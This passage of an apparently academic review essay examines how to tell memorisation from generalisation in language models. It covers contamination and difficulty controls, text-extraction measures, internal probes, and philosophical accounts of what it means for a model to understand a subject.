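| Training-data tracing: completion | How much of a text the model receives | The model reproduces the rest | Answers and the text | The text is predictable | The prompt fails to bring out stored text |
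| Training-data tracing: influence | The weight given to each document | Influential documents contain the answer | Weights and training data | The document taught the method | The relevant document is outside the sample |
| Internal measurement: probes | The information to look for | No sign of a structural model | Internal activity | The model holds it in another form | The information is present but unused |
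| Internal intervention | Activity or weights | Damage removes familiar answers and spares new ones | Weights | Familiar answers are more fragile | Memory and rule share the same parts |

Several of these false alarms have already come up. The altered GSM8K questions had larger numbers, models had stored obscure facts that they could not recall, and a linear probe read the Othello board poorly until researchers relabelled the discs.

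### A worked estimate

Suppose a model gets 90% of a set of familiar questions right and 72% of the altered versions. The simplest interpretation of the 18-point drop is that the model recalled the answers to 18% of the questions. This is correct only if the model gets the altered version wrong whenever it recalled the original answer, and right whenever it worked the original answer out.

But the change may also have made the questions harder. Let r be the share of questions the model answered from memory, and s the share of its worked-out successes that survive the change. Then

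72% = (90% − r) × s, so r = 90% − 72%/s.

If nine in ten of those successes survive, s is 0.9 and the estimate falls to 10%. If eight in ten survive, the estimate falls to zero. The two scores alone aren't enough to determine which survival rate is correct.

To decide between the estimates, researchers can write new questions of the same type as a control, keep them private, alter them in the same way and give the model both versions. The model has no answers to recall for either version, so any drop in its score must come from the change itself. If the score stays the same, s is 1 and the estimate of 18% stands. If it falls from 89% to 80%, about nine in ten successes have survived, and 10% is the better estimate.

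The control needs many questions. With 200 private ones, chance alone could put s anywhere from about 0.86 to 0.94, and r anywhere from 6% to 14%. The estimate of r may also be too low, because a model that recalls the original answer may still solve the changed version. If s were 0.9 and the model solved the changed versions of half the recalled items, the true value of r would be 22.5%.

Opoku and Banahene (2026) use private questions as a control for rewording in *CleanScore*. They point out that human ratings of difficulty can't replace this control, because a reworded question may be harder for a particular model than it looks to people.

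### Other controls for difficulty

Private questions are expensive to write. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses other models as the control instead. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 72% on a public test and 60% on a comparison test. Judging by the other models, a model that scores 60% on the comparison test should score only 37% on the public one, so this model does 35 points better than expected. Comparing its two scores directly would have shown a gap of only 12 points, because the comparison test is much easier. However, the other models may have trained on the public test too, which would make the method less likely to detect a problem.

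A tester could also match questions by difficulty before comparing them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each question from the answers of 12 models, and the estimates hardly change when any one model is left out. But the estimates could still mislead, because a hard question would look easy if most of the 12 models had memorised it.

Matching test sets can itself introduce an error. When researchers remade the ImageNet test set, they tried to match the new pictures to the old ones by how readily people agreed with each picture's label. Image classifiers scored 11.7 points lower on the new set. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured that agreement again and corrected for a statistical bias in the matching, which left only about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained.

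Altered items can also require a skill unrelated to the one being tested. Two groups of critics gave GPT-4 letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, and took its poor results as a sign that it depended on familiar material. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the puzzles require counting positions in a list, which language models do badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to find the positions, it did about as well as people.

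This explanation is plausible, but the two conditions differed in more than how the counting was done. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it worked without code, but it usually wrote out its reasoning when it used code, and that may account for some of the improvement. Running GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would have separated the two effects.

### Memory that survives a change

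Testers often check for contamination by rewording questions, but this can miss most of its effect. Opoku and Banahene trained four small language models on 100 GSM8K questions and held out another 100 for comparison. Training on a question raised accuracy by 25 points on its original wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. A tester who compared the two wordings would find a gap of only 6 points, about a quarter of the 25-point effect.

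The accuracy of StableLM, one of the four models, rose more on the new wording (21 points) than on the original (18 points), so comparing the two would have given no sign of contamination.

The rewordings kept the numbers and the answer, so a remembered answer was still correct. Items altered to change the answer avoid this problem. The 19 points may also include some real improvement in solving these particular problems, and changing the numbers would have helped to show how much. The models also had fewer than 2 billion weights and were deliberately trained on a concentrated set of leaked questions, so the proportion may be quite different in ordinary training.

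An alteration can also fail to hide what it was meant to hide. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can work out a language's grammar from translated sentences, so it disguises the languages with a letter cipher. When the cipher only swapped letters within a language's own alphabet, Qwen3.6 still named three to nine languages in each run. It cited the accented letters, which can identify a language; "ę" and "ł" together, for example, point to Polish. The final version replaces those letters too.

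### Reciting and predicting

A completion test can also overstate memorisation when the text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measure this by running the same test on text the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. It produced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases. For comparable passages from articles dated after its training data ended, they put the rate at 1.84%, so predictable text could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorisation.

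The same comparison works for a single passage. If N matched passages from outside the training data are available, the tester calculates

p = (1 + number of matched passages with at least as high a score) / (N + 1),

where the score is the probability the model gives to the text. If four of 999 matched passages score at least as high, p is 0.005, and predictability alone is an unlikely explanation.

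A passage that fails this test may still be memorised, because another prompt might produce it. A passage can also pass the test and almost never appear in the model's output. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. After removing quotations from older sources, they found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages to which the model assigned a higher probability than to anything in the later book. Only 12.3% of the earlier book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, so asking a model to recite a text may miss most of what the model has stored.

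Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare prompts instead of passages. If p is the start of a training passage and s is the rest, they calculate

P(s | p) / P(s),

where P(s) is the average probability of s after 5,000 random pieces of training text. The ratio is high if the model produces s mainly after its own beginning, and low if s is a common phrase that it might produce anywhere. By this measure, 55–90% of the sequences that the usual test labels as memorised were merely common. On 50 passages, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with a more expensive measure that retrains the model without each passage.

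The 90% figure comes from names only four tokens long, so it is weak evidence about longer text. A low ratio rules out dependence on one particular passage, but not memorisation in general. One of the low-scoring examples is "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski". No rule implies the prosecutor's name, so a model that supplies it has memorised it, probably from many documents.

### Memorisers that seem to learn rules

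Some researchers look at the order in which a model learns things. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) re-examines a study in which Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning recorded which words GPT-2 predicted after various verbs during training. Verbs like "give" and "sell" became distinguishable as a group from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before the verbs within each group began to differ. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstract classes first. A simple word-counting program showed the opposite order, which seemed to support their conclusion.

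Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners that keep a separate tally for each verb and share nothing between verbs, so they cannot represent a class at all. If a learner has seen n words after a verb, and c of them were the word t, it estimates the probability of t as

(c + k) / (n + kV),

where V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 words, and k determines how cautious the learner is. When k is 0.001, the first word after a verb immediately gets a probability of about 0.5. When k is 1, it gets about 0.002.

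With k at 0.1 or below, individual verbs diverged first in 98–99% of the simulations. With k at 1, the classes separated first in 70% of them, and individual verbs diverged first in only 17%. The cautious learner produces the supposed sign of abstraction because the two criteria differ. A class is detected once verbs are consistently closer to their own group than to the other, however small the distances. Verbs within a group count as diverging only when they reach a fixed distance from one another, which takes a cautious learner longer.

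GPT-2 may have learned abstract classes, but the order of events is not evidence that it did. The simulations used artificial verbs, though the result held across a wide range of settings. They are a good reason to run any test of abstraction on more than one kind of pure memoriser first, since the word-counting program was also a memoriser and gave the opposite result.

### Matching inside the network

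Tests that use a model's internal activity still need matched items. A probe trained to separate familiar questions from new ones will use any difference between them, including topic, style and difficulty. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites earlier work in which a classifier separated the "seen" and "unseen" texts in a popular collection without using the language model. The unseen texts were newer, so they covered different topics.

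Braun also warns against reading the model's activity after the answer has appeared. If contamination has raised the model's accuracy, a probe may detect only that the model has answered correctly, which the tester already knew.

Braun corrected for surface differences by estimating their effect on the probe and subtracting it. The method worked in simulations but not on real Pythia models, where the correction varied more than the signal being corrected. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence, but it rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the correction. The method detected no contamination in any model, even those that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

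### Why sound tests can disagree

Two tests of the same model can give different results and both be correct. In the worked example, suppose the model recalls 10% of the answers and can solve 89% of questions of this kind. It would score 90% on the familiar set and 89% on a fresh one. The fresh questions show that memory adds only one point to the score, while the altered ones, with the control, show that the model used memory for a tenth of the questions. Memory adds so little because the model could have solved most of the questions it recalled.

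Tests also differ in how far they move from the original item. Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three ways a score can fail to carry over: to new wordings of the same questions, to new questions of the same type, and to a different test of the same skill. A model that has stored the content of a question may still answer it correctly when it is reworded, but fail on new questions of the same type. If the model has instead learned a heuristic for one style of question, it may handle new questions in that style and fail on a different test of the same skill.

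Memory and a rule can both contribute to a single answer, as they did in Liu and Lu's network. A behavioural test measures what determines the final answer, so it would miss a rule that memorised errors have masked. An internal test would find the rule because it measures what the network has available.

Finally, researchers define memorisation in different ways. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a German speaker and an English speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed much of it from knowing German, so reciting it takes less memorisation. One definition counts both speakers as having memorised the paragraph, while another subtracts what each could have guessed.

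Ghosh and colleagues applied both kinds of definition to one training run on an artificial language. When they counted a string as memorised once the model's loss on it fell below a fixed level, the most common of three strings was memorised first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. When they instead compared the loss with that of a model trained without the string, the order reversed. Common strings share more of their structure with other strings, so a model can predict them well without having seen them.

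Disagreements about whether memorisation or generalisation comes first may come from different definitions of memorisation. Wang and colleagues count as memorisation only what goes beyond perfect knowledge of the grammar, and they find it late in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) compares the loss on memorised passages with the loss on other text. In the Pythia models, the two losses separate within the first 1% of training, while the model is still learning basic English. The two studies also use different training data, so the definitions may not explain the whole disagreement.

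### Testing one subject at a time

To find out where a particular system relies on memory, a tester can start with cheap checks and repeat the following steps for each subject:

1. If the test is multiple-choice, hide the questions and show only the answer options, as *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) does. A score no better than guessing rules out the possibility that the options give the answers away.
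2. Ask the model to complete the test questions from their first part, along with matching questions written after its training. A clear difference rules out the assumption that the test was new to it. The absence of a difference rules out nothing.
3. Set unpublished questions. A score well above guessing rules out recall of answers as the whole explanation, though heuristics remain possible.
4. Alter the public and unpublished questions in the same way. If the score on the public questions falls much further, greater difficulty can't be the whole explanation.
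5. Repeat the failed items with a calculator, code or room for a chain of thought. If the model still fails, slips in counting or arithmetic are probably not the cause.
6. Keep the rule the same and move to unusual cases, such as rare cipher shifts or chess positions with too many knights. Continued success rules out heuristics that work only on the usual cases.
7. If the weights are available, look for a structural model and change it. If the answers change as the rule predicts, the representation is not an unused by-product.

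The last step gives the strongest evidence when it produces a double dissociation. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) proposes testing for one by disrupting recall circuits to see whether reasoning survives, and then doing the reverse.

The prompt and the amount of reasoning allowed should stay the same across subjects, except where a step deliberately changes them. More reasoning cut GPT-5's illegal chess moves so sharply that the change could easily have been mistaken for a difference between two subjects.

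Each subject also needs far more questions than testers often use. Reddy M and Karmakar took nine from each MMLU subject. With that many, the score of a model that gets 80% right on average has a standard error of 13 points. Opoku and Banahene calculated that their full procedure would detect a ten-point advantage from familiar wording on GSM8K only 5% of the time with 200 test questions and 60 private control questions, and 58% of the time with 800 and 200. Few testers could use that many questions for all 57 MMLU subjects, so a reliable profile will probably have to cover a handful of subjects in depth.

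## What an uneven profile does to the claim that a system understands

People disagree about what to call a system that derives some of its answers and recalls others, so even a reliable profile doesn't settle whether the system understands. The debate often starts from the philosopher Ned Block's argument about a machine that looks up everything it says.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine could pass for an intelligent person, although it only searches a list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

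Nobody could build Block's machine. If a person had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, the list would need 10⁶⁰ conversations. Block's point still holds, because it is about what the word "intelligent" means, and an imaginary machine is enough for that. But size does limit real systems. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, so it can't be taking its replies from a complete list of conversations.

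Real systems can use a list for part of their work. Many chess programs play the first moves from a stored collection called an opening book, then calculate once the game leaves the book. Using both methods in one game doesn't change how the program produced each move, so Block's argument applies only to the moves from the book. Someone who sees only the moves may not know where the book ends, and so may think the program calculated its opening or looked up its later moves.

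### Uneven results on real work

Current language models are uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

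Scores on the index vary by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

An uneven profile does not show that a model has memorised anything. A person can be better at mathematics than at graphic design without having learned either by rote. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in real work. Benchmark designers often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmark. Only this last reason might involve memorised answers, and training for a benchmark can also teach general methods.

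### When an exam for people works for a model

An exam contains only a small sample of the possible questions about a subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will keep making the same mistake, so one or two questions are enough to reveal it.

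To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S with the following property:

if a person's f agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*.

Suppose the task is to mark which of ten poems are haiku. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to mark them. If people only ever use the correct one and three mistaken ones, an examiner needs to ask about at most three poems, one to expose each mistake. But if a model could have any of the 1,024 interpretations, the examiner would have to ask about all ten. A human exam is therefore a valid test for a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings resemble human ones. If a model correctly answers the questions that are enough to test people, called the keystone, but still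 has the wrong interpretation, it has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend.

The argument doesn't show that models have such misunderstandings, so the team tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The keystone was a definition, which the models gave correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use each concept by judging whether an example fitted it, producing a new example, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit.

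After defining a concept correctly, models still got about 28% of the judgements wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.) They also got 40% of the new examples and 40% of the edits wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

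The results for new examples also varied by subject. These are the percentages that some of the models got wrong:

| Model | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 78 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 | 100 | 18 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67 | 100 | 27 |

Each figure comes from at most a dozen answers, and some tasks required much more than understanding the concept. One game-theory task was to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs for two players so that a given number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Some versions also required every number in the table to be different. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake on this task. The answers about psychological biases have a different weakness, because three psychologists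 judged whether each Reddit post showed a bias and the majority view became the correct answer even if one disagreed.

The study's largest gap is that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't measure how often people make such mistakes. Students sometimes memorise a definition they can't apply, so defining a concept correctly may not show that a person understands it either.

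The researchers tried to address this by requiring models to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, which improved the results only modestly. But they then counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten further questions without a mistake. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

### Models that disagree with themselves

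A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether each one fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time.

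GPT-4o's contradictions are a problem for the formal theory, which assumes that a model has a single interpretation f. In the rhyme example, GPT-4o could tell whether words rhymed in a finished poem, but it didn't use that ability when writing one. This kind of failure may come from how the model produces text rather than from a misunderstanding of rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test. A model that answered an MMLU exam question correctly had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. It also had to grade versions of those answers into which it had deliberately put an error. The grades were wrong, or contradicted the model's own answers, 31% of the time. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test would not detect cases where a model accepted its own wrong answers.

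The measured rate is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding, but a slip in calculation or a failed attempt to insert an error would also count as a disagreement. o3-mini contradicted itself 33% of the time on this test but almost never about its examples, so the two tests probably measure different defects.

### Four conditions for understanding

Freeborn proposes an account that doesn't use human mistakes as the standard. It concerns one property of a subject at a time, such as the sum of two numbers or the shape of an orbit. A system understands the property to the extent that it meets four conditions:

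1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the subject.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, called bridge principles, connect the model to the subject.
4. The system can use the model to derive approximately correct answers about the property.

In the modular-addition network, the bridge principles include the convention that a certain input symbol stands for the number 57, and the rule that the highest-scoring output is the answer. Freeborn counts such links as part of the system only if they are in place before anyone uses it and work automatically, which excludes a researcher's probe. By the same reasoning, if a language model automatically sends sums to a calculator, the two might understand addition as one system, even if the model alone does not.

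To test the second condition, Freeborn suggests changing things that shouldn't matter. If p(ω) is the system's answer about a situation ω, and π is a change that leaves the correct answer the same, then the system should satisfy

p(π(ω)) ≈ p(ω)

for every such change. Understanding comes in degrees, and a system has more of it if its answers survive a wider range of changes. But a remembered answer can also survive a change that leaves the correct answer the same, as Opoku and Banahene found with reworded questions. Freeborn calls this stability necessary, not sufficient, and adds a requirement that the system's description should not grow with every new training example.

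An experiment with Mars shows why Freeborn ties understanding to particular properties. Freeborn built two systems to fit Tycho Brahe's 16th-century observations of the planet. One fitted curves to its position in the sky over time. This system captured real regularities, including the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards, but had no representation of an orbit. The other had to explain the same positions by motion along an ellipse. It estimated an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093.

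Both systems understood something about how Mars appears to move, but only the second tracked the shape of its path. Freeborn acknowledges that it is debatable how much of that success is due to the network, because the ellipse was built in.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is that deep learning systems often do understand properties of their subjects, but in disconnected pieces. The pieces typically have five features:

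- Symbolic misalignment: the network's internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject.
- Non-reducibility: many locally useful mappings do the work that a few general principles could do.
- Local fracturing: a small change in the input can bring a different piece into play, even if nothing important has changed.
- Proxy-dependent fragmentation: the network relies on a regularity that holds only in its training data.
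- Representational fragmentation: the underlying factors mix together across many units, so nobody can easily separate or reuse them.

Freeborn connects the last of these with a version by Kumar and colleagues (2025), the Fractured Entangled Representation hypothesis. They argue that training a network purely to meet an objective can split one ability into several redundant fragments and tangle those fragments with other abilities. The network may then be hard to adapt, because changing one ability disturbs others. This can happen even when every output is excellent, so a test of the outputs alone might not detect it.

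Freeborn gives three reasons why patchworks are common. They are available because a network large enough to memorise random labels also has room for many partial solutions. They are easy to find because training improves the network in small steps and can settle on a useful cue before it reaches a general rule. And they are stable because, once the errors are small, training does little to reorganise a solution that already works. Something else has to favour the simpler solution, as weight decay did for modular addition.

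The explanation is plausible, but the hypothesis is hard to test because it is about what systems "often" or "characteristically" do, which allows for exceptions. In all four of Freeborn's own examples, the system acquired some real understanding. The evidence for fracture comes mostly from other people's studies, including Nikankin and colleagues' work on the bag of heuristics. But the later work on Llama's addition neurons showed that researchers can mistake a shared mechanism for a patchwork if they look at its parts one at a time.

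Freeborn takes a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis that explains why fracture matters when judging a system. In a unified theory, evidence for one part also supports the others. Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" if it merely joins independent claims, so that evidence for one does not support the rest. A correct answer to 100 + 50 is a reason to expect a correct answer to 101 + 50 once the modular-addition network has learned the rule, but not while the network is only memorising. When a system's profile is uneven, success in one area is therefore weaker evidence for claims about another.

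Freeborn leaves large language models for later work because they raise two questions that people often confuse. One is whether a model understands the structure of language. The other is whether this gives it any understanding of the world that language describes. A model could pass every test of grammar and still have no accurate representation of, say, how bridges stand up.

### Three tiers in one model

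Beckmann and Queloz apply the idea of understanding to language models. They start from a common view in philosophy that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. The feature also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it claimed to be the bridge.

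Understanding of the state of the world connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. It also includes tracking facts that change, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. The main example is the modular-addition network.

The middle tier conflicts with the definition of understanding used so far. No rule implies that Marie Curie was a physicist, so a model that supplies this fact has memorised it. Beckmann and Queloz hold that this can still count as a kind of understanding if the model has linked its concept of Curie to its concept of a physicist, instead of storing a string of words. Unlike a stored string, linked concepts let a model use the fact in sentences it has never seen. But calling both this and the addition rule "understanding" makes it easy to confuse them.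 A model might, for example, have a good concept of every word in an exam question and still recall the answer instead of working it out.

According to Beckmann and Queloz, a major difference between models and people is that models use all three tiers of understanding in parallel with stored text and simple heuristics. This also affects how far anyone should trust a model, because it can have a good mechanism available and still use a shortcut. Othello-GPT seems to do this late in the game.

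Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallised from fluid understanding, terms they adapt from psychology. Crystallised understanding relies on circuits that formed in training and no longer change, though the model can apply them to new cases. Fluid understanding would mean working out an unfamiliar rule while answering. A model could be strong in one and weak in the other even within a single subject, so testing it on familiar rules with new numbers doesn't show whether it can work out new rules.

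### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics would deny that a language model understands anything even if its profile were perfectly even. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language.

Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns their patterns of conversation so well that it can take one person's place. But it has never encountered the things they talk about, so when the other person faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give useful help.

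Other sceptics argue from simplicity that a model trained to predict the next word could do well by learning which words tend to follow which, so anyone who claims it has learned more should have to prove it. Beckmann and Queloz agree that this is the simplest explanation, but reply that the training task doesn't determine how a model performs it. For particular tasks, the interventions on Othello-GPT and on Llama's addition neurons provide the proof these sceptics ask for.

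A subtler objection is that researchers can detect a structure in a system that doesn't understand it. A climate model contains no variable for jet streams, the fast winds high in the atmosphere, but a scientist could still detect them in its output, and nobody would conclude that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz, who credit the comparison to an anonymous reviewer, answer that Othello-GPT stores its board in a simple form and that changing the stored board changes its moves. That is a good answer to the worry that the board exists only in the researcher's interpretation. But it doesn't show that the network knows its symbols stand for discs, and Bender and Koller's argument is about that kind of connection between symbols and things.

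Their argument is weakest for models that also train on pictures, like the one with the Golden Gate feature, although a sceptic could reply that picture files are just more data. If the argument is right, even a model that answered everything correctly would not understand, so an uneven profile is no evidence for the argument. Sceptics and defenders can agree on every result about which answers a model derives and still disagree about whether to call that understanding.

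### What one failure or one success proves

Public debate often shifts in response to single results. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes the "intellectual whiplash" of seeing Apple's critique of reasoning models followed by gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the solution of a famous open problem.

A single failure doesn't show that a system has no understanding. A system that has a complete structural model but slips on 2% of questions has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in a test of 50. Even constant failure can mislead, as when memorised errors masked the rule in Liu and Lu's network. Failures are more informative when they follow a pattern. If a system keeps giving the old answer to altered items, or fails whenever a number has more than a certain number of digits, there is good reason to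 exclude those cases from the claim that it understands.

One success doesn't show full understanding, even if it is the proof of an open conjecture. Repeated success adds less evidence than people might expect, because a system that fails one question in ten will still get 20 in a row right about 12% of the time. And if all 20 questions are of the same kind, even a perfect score is weak evidence about other kinds, unless there is a separate reason to think the same mechanism handles them.

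A third inference starts from the fact that human competence is patchy too. Freeborn points out that a physicist catches a ball without using Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the moon. Much human skill is unspoken and works only in familiar conditions. This is a good reply to the claim that patchy competence can't be understanding, because the same standard would deny understanding to people.

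Similar total scores don't show that models and people understand equally well, or in the same way. In Fascendini and colleagues' experiment with famous riddles and altered versions of them, nine models averaged about 68% overall and people averaged about 66%. The comparison with people is imperfect, but the models did much better on the famous riddles and the people on the altered ones. Mancoridis and colleagues warn of this possibility, and it remains a reason for caution despite the weaknesses of their experiment. An employer who knows that a human applicant can do the hard cases can usually assume that the applicant can do the easy ones, but the same assumption may be wrong for a model.

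### How large a subject should be

"Arithmetic" is too broad a subject for most claims about understanding, because a score of 75% on a test that is half addition and half multiplication could mean 98% on one and 52% on the other. A subject can also be too narrow. If 7 × 8 counts as a subject by itself, then a child who has memorised the answer would count as understanding it, and so would a lookup table, because there is no new case to test whether either could derive the answer.

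Votsis's distinction suggests a better way to draw the boundaries between subjects. For a given system, two kinds of question belong to the same subject if the same mechanism answers both, making success on one a good reason to expect success on the other. These subjects may differ from school subjects. Llama uses the same neurons to add numbers and to count months, so those tasks belong together to some extent. Addition in base nine may need to be separate from addition in base ten, even though a teacher would explain both with one rule.

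Some boundaries appear only in the results. For example, nearly all of GPT-5's illegal chess moves with moderate reasoning came when its king was in check, and few people would have thought in advance to treat those positions separately. But searching the results for boundaries can also produce false ones. If a tester divides the results in 20 independent ways, and each has a 5% chance of producing a significant difference by luck, there is a 64% chance of at least one false boundary. The tester should therefore confirm any new boundary on fresh questions.

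Once the boundaries of a system's ability are clear, a claim that it understands can state the range it covers. For example, "Llama understands arithmetic" could become "Without writing out its working, Llama 3.1 8B correctly adds 98% of pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and it does so partly by combining their positions on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10." The longer claim specifies the version of the model, the conditions, the range of questions, the success rate and the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests support the success rate, and Feucht and colleagues' interventions support the mechanism. The claim doesn't cover multiplication or longer numbers. To extend it to four-digit sums, researchers would have to show that the model gets them right and that disabling the same neurons still makes it fail.
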